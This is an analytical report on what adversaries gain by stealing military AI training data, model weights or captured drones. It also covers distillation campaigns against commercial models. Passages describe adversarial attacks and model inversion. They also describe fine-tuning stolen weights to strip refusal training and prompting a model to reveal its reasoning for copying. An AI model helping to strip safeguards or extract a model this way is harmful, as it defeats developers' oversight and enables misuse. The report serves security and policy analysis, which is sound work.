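Some thieves will want to build a recogniser more than to defeat one. Labelling is a large part of the work that stolen data saves them. If each of Ukraine's 5 million annotated frames took 30 seconds to label, the whole set took about 42,000 hours, or 21 years of work for one person. A rich country could easily pay for that, but it couldn't easily buy the footage, which the Ministry of Defence says came from tens of thousands of combat flights (*Ukraine is the first country in the world*, 2026).

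An adversary that stole Ukraine's combat footage would save years of collection and perhaps avoid having to fight a war to get it. Even the United States is short of such footage, according to Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*. American warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, but the navy stores only a tiny part of it. Most American and Israeli combat footage comes from overhead surveillance and from fighting weaker opponents, which makes it a poor substitute for Ukraine's record of a conventional war with heavy drone use. Synthetic footage is improving but can't yet reliably replace real footage.

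The ability is worth having. Models trained on the Ukrainian data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time, according to ministry figures that Antoniuk reported. A thief wouldn't reach that level with the frames alone, because Ukraine also has the drones, the battle-management system and skilled operators.

Pictures of tanks are of limited use to a thief whose enemies drive other types. But Antoniuk reported that the collection also includes infantry and drones. Soldiers on foot look much the same from the air whichever army they belong to, so frames showing them would be useful to almost anyone.

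### What the pictures give away

An adversary can learn secrets from stolen combat footage without training a model on it. The footage can show where and when it was filmed, how good the cameras are, and how its owner fights. According to Steckler and Winter-Levy, the Ukrainian collection includes strikes and the manoeuvres that targets made to escape them. An adversary could sort the clips by outcome, see which manoeuvres failed, and teach its drivers the ones that worked.

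Labels reveal how much the owner knows about the adversary's equipment. If the owner gives two kinds of launcher the same label, it either can't tell them apart or doesn't think the difference matters. If it distinguishes a command vehicle from an otherwise identical truck by a single aerial, the adversary learns that moving the aerial would make the vehicle harder to identify.

These gains are hard to measure and vary from frame to frame, but they don't depend on transfer, so RAND's doubts about adversarial attacks don't apply to them. Printed patterns fail above 30 metres, but a programme that dismissed the theft of its frames for that reason would overlook most of the harm.

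### How long the loss lasts

RAND's figures suggest that a programme would achieve very little by retraining its model from different random weights after discovering the theft, although the team didn't design the test to answer that question. A thief with the frames and the design would have a surrogate that differed from the retrained model only in its random numbers. In the fourth row of the table above, which covers this situation, the attack cut accuracy by 63 points, compared with 65 when the attacker had the weights.

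Fresh data of the same kind might not help much either. An attacker who knew the design but had different data still cut accuracy by 58 percentage points. The work of Ilyas and colleagues suggests why: new pictures of the same kind of scene contain the same fragile features. Both comparisons come from a small network under a digital attack, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen with the drone.

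RAND also tried splitting the training data into three parts and training a separate model on each, so that the owner could replace a stolen model with a spare. Each was weaker than a single model trained on all the data. Under the same attack, by someone with no inside knowledge, the three models scored 10% to 12%, while the single model scored 18%.

New data that showed the trick itself did work. In a separate test with radar images of vehicles, the researchers simulated the effect of placing small metal reflectors on the vehicles. The model's detection score, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 57 to 32. After they retrained the model on images with reflectors, it scored 56.

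But the owner has to notice the trick first. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a software update takes hours and training staff takes weeks, but that the time to detect an attack varies greatly and depends partly on luck. A tank the drone has missed doesn't appear on the operator's screen, so nobody knows to investigate. If the owner knows a thief has its frames, it can look for the gaps in them without waiting for evidence from the front.

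The drone team may also need longer to fill a gap in the data than the thief needs to find it. If the thief learns in March that the frames contain almost no snow, the team may have to wait until November to film any. In the meantime it can add artificial snow to summer pictures, but the results are less certain.

The stolen copy also loses value, and how quickly depends on how fast the owner adds new frames. The German broadcaster DW put Ukraine's collection at more than two million hours of drone footage, growing by over five terabytes a day, so a single stolen copy would soon be out of date. A peacetime programme that adds a few thousand frames a year has much less of this protection, because its stolen frames might still describe the current model several years later.

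### The American order to open up data

Training data are useful only if engineers can get at them, and DoD has recently been trying to make that easier. In a strategy memo of 9 January (Department of War, 2026), the defence secretary told every part of the department to maintain catalogues of its data at all levels of classification, and to deliver its current catalogues to the department's chief digital and AI office within 30 days. That office can order the release of any of the department's data to users with a security clearance and a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Anyone who refuses a request from the office has seven days to justify the refusal to a senior official.

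The memo's reason is that "our data advantage is meaningless if our developers and operators cannot exploit it." That is fair, because if the drone team can't get frames from another unit's sensors, its model will miss vehicles that a better-supplied team's model would find. The catalogues could also help with security, because DoD's auditors found in 2020 that the department didn't have a reliable list even of its AI projects.

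But the catalogues would also show a thief which datasets exist and how to reach them. Wider access means more people who might leak. Suppose that each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the frames in a given year, through malice or carelessness. The chance of at least one leak is about 2% with 20 people and about 86% with 2,000. The risk varies between people, and good monitoring lowers it, but the number of users matters even if they all have clearances.

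The order also puts the burden on the official who wants to refuse. A collection may be sensitive only as a whole, which is hard to demonstrate in seven days if nobody has written a classification guide for it. The memo adds a board that can waive requirements that slow AI work, but not those Congress has enacted, such as the security framework in Section 1513.

### Training commercial models on secrets

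In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that DoD was planning to have AI companies train versions of their models on classified information. These would be separate versions for military use, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. It is unclear whether this training has begun.

General models are trained mostly on the open internet, which contains little about how a modern battle unfolds, so a model trained on intelligence reports might understand an analyst's question much better. But the reports would have to be moved to systems that a company's software, and perhaps its staff, can work with, which puts them at risk. The resulting weights would also be sensitive, because a trained model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data.

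Training a model on reports also makes access rules harder to apply. An office can let an analyst read one report and withhold another, but a model trained on both may draw on either in its answers, whoever is asking. The office can avoid much of this problem by keeping the reports in a separate store that the model can search only when the user has permission, but the model then learns less from them.

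If a military trains its suppliers' models on secret data, each change of supplier produces another set of weights trained on that data. By September 2026, DoD had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic's models, an official told Vincent. If DoD had trained those models on secret reports, it would have had to repeat the training with each new supplier and make sure the old weights were destroyed or locked away.

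### Ukraine's shared battlefield data

Ukraine has gone further than any other country in letting outsiders use its training data. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, January 2026) describes the Dataroom, a secure environment that Ukraine built with the American software company Palantir so that Ukrainian defence firms could train and test models. *Понад 100 українських компаній отримали доступ до бойових даних для навчання ШІ* (УНН) reports that more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access by June 2026, many of them working on ways to spot Shahed attack drones.

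The government opened the data to allies on 12 March (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). Britain was the first foreign partner to join the Avengers platform, and up to 12 British companies can now train models there (Mukhina, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, 2026). Ukraine also plans to merge Avengers with the Dataroom (Компьютерное Обозрение, *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей*). A merger would leave fewer systems to defend, but a break-in could expose more data.

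The ban on downloads matters because the labelled frames, the most valuable part of the collection, take up fairly little space. If each frame is half a megabyte, 5 million of them come to 2.5 terabytes, which fits on one portable drive. The two million hours of raw video would be far harder to carry off.

Steckler and Winter-Levy make a good case for sharing on these terms. Ukraine gets better autonomous drones sooner than its own engineers could build them, and its partners have a reason to keep supporting it. Because the partners can't take the videos away, they must return for new ones, and a single centre in the ministry can change or withdraw their access. If Ukraine had handed over copies, it would have lost most of that bargaining power at once. A theft could have the same effect if the thief passed the frames on.

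Keeping such data locked up also has a drawback, because footage loses value every month and improves no drones until someone trains on it. Ukraine is at war and needs those improvements now, so its choice not to lock the data up is easier to justify than the same choice would be for a country at peace.

The ban on downloads protects the secrets in the pictures fairly well, but it does much less to keep Russia from getting surrogate models. Companies that train models on the platform can use them in their own products, and those models are trained on the same frames as many of Ukraine's own models. Russia could therefore get a useful surrogate without breaking into the ministry, either by stealing a model from whichever of the 100 or more companies had the weakest computer security or by recovering one from a crashed drone.

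## What an adversary gains from a stolen model

Hackers have already stolen part of a system much like the imaginary drone's. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a group whose methods fit Russian state espionage copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took the complete software development kit for a drone vision system. The group spent several days reverse-engineering the system and worked out its architecture, parts list and suppliers, as well as details of an unannounced product. Anthropic doesn't say whether the kit included a model's weights, which would let the thieves do much more than list the parts.

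### What the weights allow

A thief needs the design as well as the weights to run the drone's recogniser, but can infer much of the design from the weights. They come in blocks whose dimensions match the steps of the calculation. A first block of 64 × 3 × 3 × 3 numbers, for example, almost certainly means that the first step uses 64 small filters, each three pixels by three, to scan the three colours of the picture.

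Once the model runs, the thief can adapt it. It can already pick a vehicle out of shaky aerial video, so training it to recognise a new type usually takes far fewer labelled pictures than training a model from scratch. A thief whose enemies drive different tanks can therefore still get some use from it.

The thief can also test the model without limit and attack it more efficiently. A colour frame of 640 by 640 pixels contains about 1.2 million numbers. An attacker who can only submit images and see the scores would need about 1.2 million tests to measure how each number affects the score for "tank". With the weights, the attacker can calculate all these effects together in about the time it takes to run the model a few times. In RAND's 2022 experiment, though, attackers with the weights did only slightly more damage than attackers with the training data and the design. The main benefit of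 the weights is that the thief doesn't have to train a surrogate model or wonder whether it makes the same mistakes as the drone's model.

### Losing the restrictions

Some of the restrictions on a general model such as Claude are in its weights, because the company has trained it to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, such as filters that screen requests and staff who close suspicious accounts. An adversary that runs the stolen weights on its own computers escapes the outside restrictions at once, and can then train the model further to stop it refusing. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this would not take much data, since training GPT-4o on 6,000 bad answers was enough to change its behaviour well beyond the subject of those answers.

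The outside restrictions can work well while the owner controls the model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company known abroad as Z.ai, tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. If they had stolen Fable's weights, those safeguards would not have stopped them.

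A military can already download capable models and retrain them as it likes. If it steals a model, it gains only the difference in ability between that model and the best free one.

The drone's restrictions, if it has any, are probably in ordinary code. For example, a rule might discard any box the model labels as an ambulance. An adversary that loads the stolen weights onto its own aircraft can leave that rule out.

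### RAND's case for guarding the weights first

RAND (2024) made an influential case that weights are the most important asset of a company that builds frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The company pays for computing power, data and better methods, and the weights contain the benefit of all three. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who took only the data or only the code would still have to pay for the rest.

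A thief who has a model's weights can run it with only its design and enough computing power. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes and generates. At that price, $1 million would pay for about 150 billion words.

RAND also thought that weights were easier to protect than a model's design or training data. Frontier weights fill terabytes, so copying them takes time and may set off an alarm. Most staff can work with the model through an interface that never releases the weights. In contrast, an engineer can memorise the design, and much of the training data comes from public websites or commercial suppliers. Still, RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

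Many specialists still agree with RAND about frontier models. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked the most important work in AI security. Hardware that protects weights, code and data while a model runs came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth. Some of the team work for RAND or for Irregular, which sells AI security testing, and they disclose that Irregular could profit from their advice.

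Most of RAND's reasons don't carry over to the drone.

| RAND's reason | Frontier language model | The drone's recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Training costs far more than a thief can easily pay | Tens or hundreds of millions of dollars | Perhaps a few hours on one chip |
| The training data are partly public | Often | No, the labelled frames are secret |
| The file is too large to copy quickly | Terabytes | Perhaps 20 megabytes |
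| The owner can keep the file behind an interface | Yes, in a data centre | No, every aircraft carries a copy |

Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, two terabytes take about 44 hours to copy and 20 megabytes take less than two seconds. Training also takes little computing power. Shumaker and colleagues trained their recognisers from scratch on a machine with two Nvidia graphics chips of a type launched in 2016.

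The recogniser is hard to reproduce because of the labelled footage, so a thief who wants to build recognisers would find the footage worth more than the weights. RAND ranks the two the other way round. The weights are still worth more to a thief who wants to hide tanks from this particular drone.

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) went further in *Mind the Gap*, arguing that an AI system is unique in the data it learns from, because its software and hardware are much like any other system's. They thought it futile to protect national security by withholding a model's weights, since adversaries can extract training data and copy models using only the models' answers. Their first argument fits the drone well, but the second depends on how well those attacks work. At least one direct test of them used pictures of military vehicles.

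### Reconstructing the training pictures

In model inversion, an attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts a picture until the model classifies it as a tank with very high confidence, whereas training adjusts the weights and keeps the pictures fixed. On its own, this tends to produce patterns that look like noise, so attackers usually combine it with an image generator trained on public photographs to produce realistic pictures.

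The US Military Academy at West Point sponsored the study by Shumaker and colleagues, who wanted an automatic way to measure how much information a model reveals. They attacked recognisers, collected the reconstructed pictures and scored them in four ways. "Loss" in the scores' names means information the owner loses, so a higher score is worse for the owner.

| Measure | How the team calculated it |
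|---|---|
| Quality loss | They trained a second recogniser on separate pictures and counted how many reconstructions it put in the right class. |
| Feature loss | A vision-language model, which can describe pictures in words, wrote a caption for each reconstruction. A text program then guessed the class from the caption. |
| Label loss | A vision-language model compared each class's reconstructions with a list of possible names and chose one. |
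| Model stealing loss | They trained the second recogniser further on the reconstructions, then tested this copy on the target's own training pictures. |

Each score is a percentage of correct answers. The overall score is

risk = 0.25 × quality + 0.25 × feature + 0.25 × label + 0.25 × stealing

The team rated a model low risk below 55%, medium risk from 55% to 65% and high risk above 65%. Users can change the four weightings to reflect a particular concern.

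The first tests used everyday pictures in ten classes and three well-known model designs. VGG16, the oldest, scored 69.0%, which is high risk. MobileNetV2 scored 64.3%, and ResNet50 scored 55.9%, just inside the medium band. Changing only the design therefore moved the score by 13 points, but three designs are too few to show which features cause the leak. Making 100 reconstructions per class instead of ten did not raise the risk.

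A slower attack, which took about two days to run, beat the faster attack on quality and model stealing, but its overall score was lower, at 60.7%, because it did worse on the label measure. A thief who wanted a working copy might well prefer the slower attack, which is a drawback of ranking attacks by their average score.

The team then attacked a VGG16 model that sorted military vehicles into five classes: air defence, self-propelled artillery, tanks, and two families of Soviet-designed armoured carriers, the BMP and BTR. They attacked it once with standard tools and once with tools tuned on the model's own training data. The tuned attack represents a worst case, since a real thief who had those data would not need to reconstruct them.

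| Measure | Standard tools | Tuned tools |
|---|---|---|
| Quality loss | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Feature loss | 14.6% | 27.7% |
| Label loss | 25.8% | 33.2% |
| Model stealing loss | 23.3% | 26.3% |
| Overall | 40.9% | 46.0% |

Both overall scores are in the low band, and they still overstate what the attack achieved. With standard tools, 25 of the 40.9 points come from the quality measure. The other three measures average 21.3%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing among five equal classes. With tuned tools, those three average 29.1%.

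Shumaker and colleagues warn that the quality measure does not capture what the pictures show. The attack saves only reconstructions that the target puts in the right class, and the second recogniser nearly always gave them the same label. But two recognisers can both label a picture as a tank when a person would see no tank in it, perhaps because both respond to the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019. A perfect quality score may therefore be evidence that pictures which fool one model also fool another, and little evidence of whether the training pictures have leaked.

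Training on the reconstructions made the copied model worse. This second recogniser got about 70% of its test pictures right before the extra training and 25% afterwards, or 29% with the tuned tools. The test pictures may not have been identical, but that wouldn't explain much of such a large fall.

The low scores for captions and labels are less reassuring, because the software that read the reconstructions was poor at recognising military vehicles. One of the vision-language models classified only 11% of real photographs of them correctly before tuning, and 36% after. A low score could therefore mean that the reconstruction was bad or that the software could not tell one vehicle from another, and human analysts who know the vehicles might do better. The team thinks the low scores are also partly explained by the target model's low accuracy, which was only 70% on its test pictures, so a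 more accurate model might leak more.

The study suggests that an adversary would learn much less from the drone programme's stolen weights than from its stolen frames. Even a good reconstruction would show roughly what kind of image the model classifies as a tank, but probably not which road a camera was watching on a given day. Khlaaf and colleagues' claim therefore seems too strong for a small recogniser, although one study isn't enough to be sure. The risk is greater for a language model tuned on secret reports, because language models sometimes repeat training text word for word.

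### Copying a model through its answers

An adversary can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights through distillation, which means training a second model (the student) on the answers of the first (the teacher).

According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, distillation originally meant only training a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities for every possible answer. If a drone's recogniser gives a vehicle a 70% chance of being a tank, 25% of being artillery and 5% of being a truck, a student learns more from those three numbers than from the word "tank". Commercial language models usually return only text, so most distillation today means training on another model's written answers.

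A recogniser is easy to copy this way. An adversary who has a working drone but can't extract the weights from its chip could use the drone to label their own footage. At 30 frames a second, it would label 100,000 frames in under an hour, while a person taking 30 seconds a frame would need more than 800 hours. The labels would include the drone's mistakes, which helps someone building a surrogate because the surrogate learns to make the same ones.

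With large language models, distillation can help at several stages of training, as CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains. CNAS, a Washington think tank, describes four methods:

- asking the teacher to write new training examples
- getting it to reveal its chain of thought, the working it writes before it answers
- using it to remove errors and duplicates from existing data
- having it grade the student's attempts at difficult tasks

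The last method belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and the training program strengthens whatever succeeded.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of trying to distil Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives the same month, alleging that DeepSeek persistently tried to distil leading models, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). CNAS reports that Google found a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning.

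By September, Anthropic was attributing campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It gave totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

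Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning by adding a fixed instruction to each request. At the peak, its operators sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax set up a company, with no visible link to itself, that resold access to American models. Anthropic believes the purpose was to collect the conversations.

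Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' questions to Claude without telling the customers, sent back Claude's answers and kept the exchanges for training. One relayed request exposed working passwords for a database belonging to a Russian agency linked to the defence ministry. Another, from a user Anthropic thinks was probably connected to the Chinese army, included surveillance footage from outside army sites. A military office that uses a commercial model may therefore be sending its documents to a company it has never dealt with.

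These figures come from companies that compete with the firms they accuse, and outsiders can't check them. But the US government has backed the general accusation, and Anthropic has described the methods in detail. It seems well established that large campaigns took place, but much less certain how much the copied answers improved the Chinese models.

### Distillation and the Pentagon's lead

Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that DoD's most advanced systems rely on models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so its advantage over China lasts only as long as those models are the best. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, lets Chinese companies catch up with less data and computing power, and so makes American limits on chip exports less effective. An adversary can therefore erode DoD's advantage by querying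 the public versions of the models, without breaking into military computers.

Elbaum cites a public leaderboard as evidence that the lead is shrinking: the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. He also cites a 2023 Stanford project to show how cheap copying can be, comparing its $600 cost with the $82,000 spent to train Meta's Llama model. That comparison is misleading because the Stanford project used Llama as the student and an OpenAI model as the teacher. The $600 paid only for the teacher's answers and a short final stage of training for a model that Meta had already paid to train.

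The strongest official support comes from NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named six companies, called distillation the "critical core" of their development, and said it significantly shortened their timelines and cut their costs. They also said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it leaves out the value of the copied data.

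The agencies published little evidence of how much distillation helped, and some of their dates can't be right. They said that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used American models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train its R1 and V3 models, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3.

CNAS makes a better argument, which is that the companies compete fiercely and have gone to great trouble to keep their access, so they would be making a remarkable mistake if distillation were not helping them. The quantities of data are also large. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February may amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens, whereas DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant improvements from fewer exchanges than the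 companies collected.

People who train models for a living tend to be more sceptical of distillation, in which a model is trained on another model's answers. Beren, a developer at Zyphra, an AI company that uses distillation itself, writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that copied answers mostly give a model a start. He says the big improvements come later, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, and that another model's answers can even do harm at that stage. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, agrees that much work remains after the copying, and thinks distillation matters less than it did because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final ability.

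Lambert also disputes the agencies' claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. He thinks Fable 5 came too late to have had any effect on it. Neither side has published enough to settle the question. CNAS's fourth method, using the stronger model as a grader, would give distillation a role in reinforcement learning too, but Lambert considers it too expensive and unreliable to help much.

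The most careful estimate comes from *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. The group concludes from patchy evidence that distillation might let a company reach similar ability with several times less computing power. It doubts that this would make up for the roughly tenfold shortage that many Chinese companies face. Copies also get worse as they get smaller. On a set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled copy of nearly the same working size scored 62.1%, and a copy about 25 times smaller than R1 by that measure scored 33.8%. An army that wanted a copy small enough to run on a drone would lose much of the original's general ability.

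Changes over time in the gap between American and Chinese models don't settle the argument either. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the American think tank SCSP, uses an index that combines more than 50 tests. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025 and was 5 in a later comparison. Most of the narrowing therefore came before the campaigns that companies and agencies have documented in detail. Earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed, but Chinese engineers also made real advances of their own, and SCSP accepts that the scores can't separate the two. To measure the effect of copying properly, someone would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the model nor the data,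 and that the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

On this evidence, Elbaum is right that distillation helps China to follow more closely and more cheaply, but he hasn't shown that it is the main reason the lead shrank. He also concedes that a military edge requires more than having the best model, since forces must then integrate, test and use it. A copy made through the public service contains none of the examples, documents and instructions that DoD adds for its own work.

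Narrow skills give DoD a stronger reason to worry. Epoch AI expects much larger savings for a company that wants to copy only one or two abilities, and an army may need only a few. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes published examples. Members of one Chinese army unit distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarised computer code almost as well. Researchers from two military universities and another army unit used the surrogate method, distilling several teacher models into a single stand-in and then building tools to attack it. Cheung calls distillation's role in China's AI industry "not decisive, but it is problematic". Military papers typically appear a year or two after the work, so practice has probably changed since then.

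Distilled copies also lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic found that a distilled model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges copied from the original contained little about either subject. The distilled model had learned general reasoning, which it could apply to subjects the original would have refused to discuss.

Elbaum recommends placing DoD staff inside the leading AI companies and giving the military new models some time before the public gets them. This would delay copying, because an adversary can't distil a model it can't query, but the companies would lose sales until the public release. He also recommends continually retraining the models on fresh data from military operations. That seems to offer a more durable advantage, because an adversary can't obtain those data by querying the public version.

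### When a new model restores the advantage

Replacing a stolen model doesn't take the copy away from the thief. Whether it restores the owner's advantage depends on what the thief wanted.

If the thief wanted the ability of a frontier model, the owner regains its lead by releasing a better one, which may happen quite soon. Epoch AI found that the best models anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If that continues, a thief who steals a frontier model gets its ability about four months before a comparable model is free to download. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Distillation may be part of the reason these lags are so short.

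Even a short head start can let an adversary do lasting damage. If it uses a stolen model to find a way into a military network in the first week after the theft, the owner's next model release won't remove the intruder. The owner may also be unable to bring that release forward, since a frontier model takes months to train.

If the thief puts a copy of the drone's recogniser on its own aircraft, the owner has an advantage because it knows the model better than the thief does. It can test its camouflage nets and paint against the model until it finds some that work. This advantage lasts until the thief retrains the copy on new frames, so it lasts longest against a thief who has no labelled ones.

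Replacing a stolen model helps least when the thief wants to hide from the drone that uses it. As with stolen frames, retraining on the same data with the same design achieves little, because the stolen model is still a very good surrogate for the new one. Going by RAND's 2022 figures, changing the design as well would help only a little more. Some nets would stop working, and the thief would have to find out which ones by trying them at the front.

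New frames help more, provided they show the disguises the thief has been practising. The owner can look for these by attacking its own old model as the thief would, then add the successful disguises to the training data. It can do this without knowing what the thief has found, but it has to know, or assume, that the theft has happened.

The new file must then reach every aircraft. If the programme has 3,000 drones and can update 200 a day, updating them all takes 15 days. Drones in storage may miss the update and still carry the stolen version when they are unpacked months later.

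## What an adversary gains from a captured weapon system

A programme can keep its training frames and the master copy of its weights in a guarded building, but it has to send its drones to where the enemy is. It will lose some of them in enemy territory to jamming, gunfire, flat batteries and bad landings, and each one carries the same weights file as the rest of the fleet.

Suppose the drone programme loses 200 aircraft a month, and each has a 1% chance of reaching the enemy with its memory intact. The chance that the enemy gets at least one intact drone is about 87% in the first month (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) and about 99.8% over three months. Unless its losses are very light, the programme should plan as if the enemy already has a drone whose memory it can read.

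An adversary that captures a drone can study its hardware or try to read the model's weights from the chip. If the drone still works, the adversary can also test it on its own vehicles without extracting the weights.

### Russian drones in Ukrainian workshops

Ukraine publishes a good deal of what it finds in Russian wrecks. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports the findings of Ukraine's military intelligence agency on the V2U, a strike drone that Russia was using around Sumy. Its computer was a Chinese board built around a Jetson Orin, a small module that the American company Nvidia makes for robots and cameras. The drone had only one satellite-navigation receiver. Although the agency had both the module and the receiver, it had to deduce how the drone navigated. It thought the single receiver "likely" meant that Russia had stopped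 relying on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine's Sumy Oblast*. It also thought the drone probably found its way by computer vision.

A series of captures reveals more than a single one because it shows how a weapon changes. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, traces changes in Russia's V2U drone. The drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems. Calibre Defence explains that this link used a Ukrainian SIM card and phone network, and that an operator could use it to fly the drone by hand. The drones intercepted in October and November had no modem, so nobody could have been steering them. Russia later fitted a Chinese mesh modem, which can pass signals from one drone to the next, according to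 Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency*.

There is less evidence about the V2U's software. Bondar writes that it "reportedly" runs YOLOv5, a widely used open-source vision model. If so, Ukrainian engineers can download the public version and study it for weaknesses. She also reports that the recovered software contained signs of planned versions, including one for deliveries. Each drone has distinctive wing markings, which may help the drones recognise one another in flight, but she makes clear that this is an inference from their behaviour.

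Investigators came closer to recovering a model in July 2026. A Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July and killed three people, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. Ukrainian officials and specialists concluded that operators had sent the drone towards the station and that it chose its own target in the last part of its flight. They believe Russia had trained it to recognise propane tanks. Researchers read unencrypted data on a Jetson Orin module and found pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the system would attack. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that the module came from the Zaporizhzhia wreckage, but The Insider's wording suggests that it may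 have come from another drone.

Neither account mentions the weights. But the chip can't recognise anything without them, so they were probably in the same storage. They were probably also readable, unless Russia had encrypted them separately or the explosion had damaged them. The list of targets was valuable even without the weights. If it includes propane tanks, Ukraine knows to screen them or to put decoys elsewhere.

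Such examinations are routine. Матюшенко, in *Що бачить російський дрон*, describes a hidden Ukrainian workshop where specialists study the construction, software and radio frequencies of Russian drones almost without a break. Russia uses similar parts in many weapons, so engineers who learn to read one computing module will probably find the next one easier. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson Orin and an infrared camera in a new version of the Shahed attack drone. In August 2026, Ukrainian intelligence announced that it had found the same module in a cruise missile. The Klin drone carries an older Jetson, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI-enabled "Klin" drone runs on US-made Nvidia modules*.

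Different weapons may also share a model. TechRadar reported that a recovered Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, had the same onboard setup as the V2U. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, believes that Russia is using the V2U to train its neural network. If Russia then installs that network in the Molniya too, extracting it from one wreck of either drone would compromise both fleets.

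Captured hardware shows what a drone could do, but not how well it does it. Calibre Defence argues that a drone like the V2U could readily recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, which look unlike anything else on the battlefield. It would struggle with the civilian cars that both armies use for transport, since only the soldiers getting into them mark them as military. The drone uses the same chip for both tasks, so examining the chip would not reveal this difference. A wreck can also show that a weapon is less capable than advertised. The maker of Russia's large Orion drone promoted its AI features, but according to Bondar, Ukrainian specialists who examined downed Orions found ordinary American components and little of the computing power that onboard AI needs.

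### The Hornet and the limits of Russian claims

Ukraine uses the Hornet, an American-made strike drone, against supply roads 50 to 150 kilometres behind the front. A Russian account used fragments to link the drone to its probable maker, Swift Beat, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Says New US-Linked Drone Used in Ukrainian Attack for First Time*. By May 2026, Russian forces had captured a Hornet and reverse-engineered its hardware but had not obtained the software that makes it effective, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*.

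In December, Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at a Russian drone centre, claimed to have closed that gap. He told the state news agency TASS that his team had broken into the Hornet's "brains". According to his account, reported by Миронов (2026) in *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"*, the team connected the drone's computer to a simulated flight, in which it flew missions and found and destroyed targets until the engineers understood how it worked. Kuzyakin said they had also gained access to the communication protocols and data libraries that Ukraine's army used.

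The method is plausible, because drone makers test their own flight computers in simulated flights. But Kuzyakin offered no evidence, and he had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Even if he was right, the two reports don't show how long the work took, because they give the dates of the announcements, not the dates of the capture and the break-in.

| Drone | What the captors had in hand | What they inferred or claimed |
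|---|---|---|
| V2U | Computer, sensors, some software, and modems in some versions | It navigates by computer vision, and the drones recognise one another by their wing markings |
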